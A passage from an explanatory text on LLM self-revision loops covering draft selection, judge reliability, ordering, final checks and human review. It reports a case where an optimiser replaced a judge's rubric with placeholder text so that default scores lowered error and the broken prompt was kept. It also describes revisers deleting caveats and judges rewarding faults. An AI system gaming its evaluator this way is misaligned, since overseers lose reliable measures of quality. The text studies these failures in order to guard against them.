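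Keeping earlier drafts lets a revision loop return the best version instead of the last. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) reports that a compulsory second pass over 164 programming problems fixed 4 wrong programs but broke 51 correct ones, cutting accuracy from 95.1% to 66.5%. The revised method returns the first program if the model finds no bug in it.

Drafts are easy to store, but choosing the best one requires a reliable score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an optimiser that replaced a judge's entire rubric with placeholder text. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the software recorded a default 3 for each one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept the broken prompt as its best version. Restoring an old draft also discards any good changes made since.

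### Comparing several orders

Running the revision in several orders can expose results that depend on order or chance. If the caveat survives in 60% of runs, three independent runs have a 72% chance of producing at least one notice with it and one without. A reviewer who compares the notices would see that something needs attention. Finding out whether order caused the difference takes the repeated tests described earlier, because three runs can't show that.

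The method can't detect a fault that every order produces. If the reviser always deletes the caveat, all three notices will lack it, and comparing them won't expose the deletion. The method also triples the computing power needed for revision, although this may be a better use of it than more rounds. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that repeated self-revision added little after the first pass, and recommends independent samples or external checks instead.

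Letting a judge pick the highest-scoring draft also favors faults that the judge mistakes for excellence. If 2% of drafts contain such a fault, the winner among ten independent drafts has about an 18% chance of containing one. It is safer to compare the drafts and have a person examine the differences.

### What should come last

If the safety critique comes last, no later revision can undo its fix. Putting it last also fits the earlier result that the reviser with the higher long-run accuracy should go last. But a safety revision can break other requirements. It can also create new safety problems, as Shukla and colleagues found when they asked for more secure code.

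The last step of a revision loop should be a check that does not change the draft. If the draft fails, the loop has to revise it and repeat the whole check. Some drafts may never pass, so the loop also needs a limit after which a person takes over.

An independent final reviewer can catch faults that the loop's own judge has learned to overlook or reward. The evidence on shared dialogue and old scores suggests hiding both from the reviewer. However, a reviewer with no knowledge of how the draft changed may miss deletions. Showing the reviewer the initial draft and the full list of requirements, but no scores or dialogue, would help with both problems. Even then, the reviewer can't see effects outside the text, such as a fall in sign-ups, and a reviewer that uses the same model as the loop may miss the same faults.

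Human review costs the most, particularly if it happens during the loop as well as at the end. Shukla and colleagues recommend human review between rounds, with no more than three consecutive rounds by a model alone. They chose that limit because flaws increased in later rounds, but they did not test whether it works.
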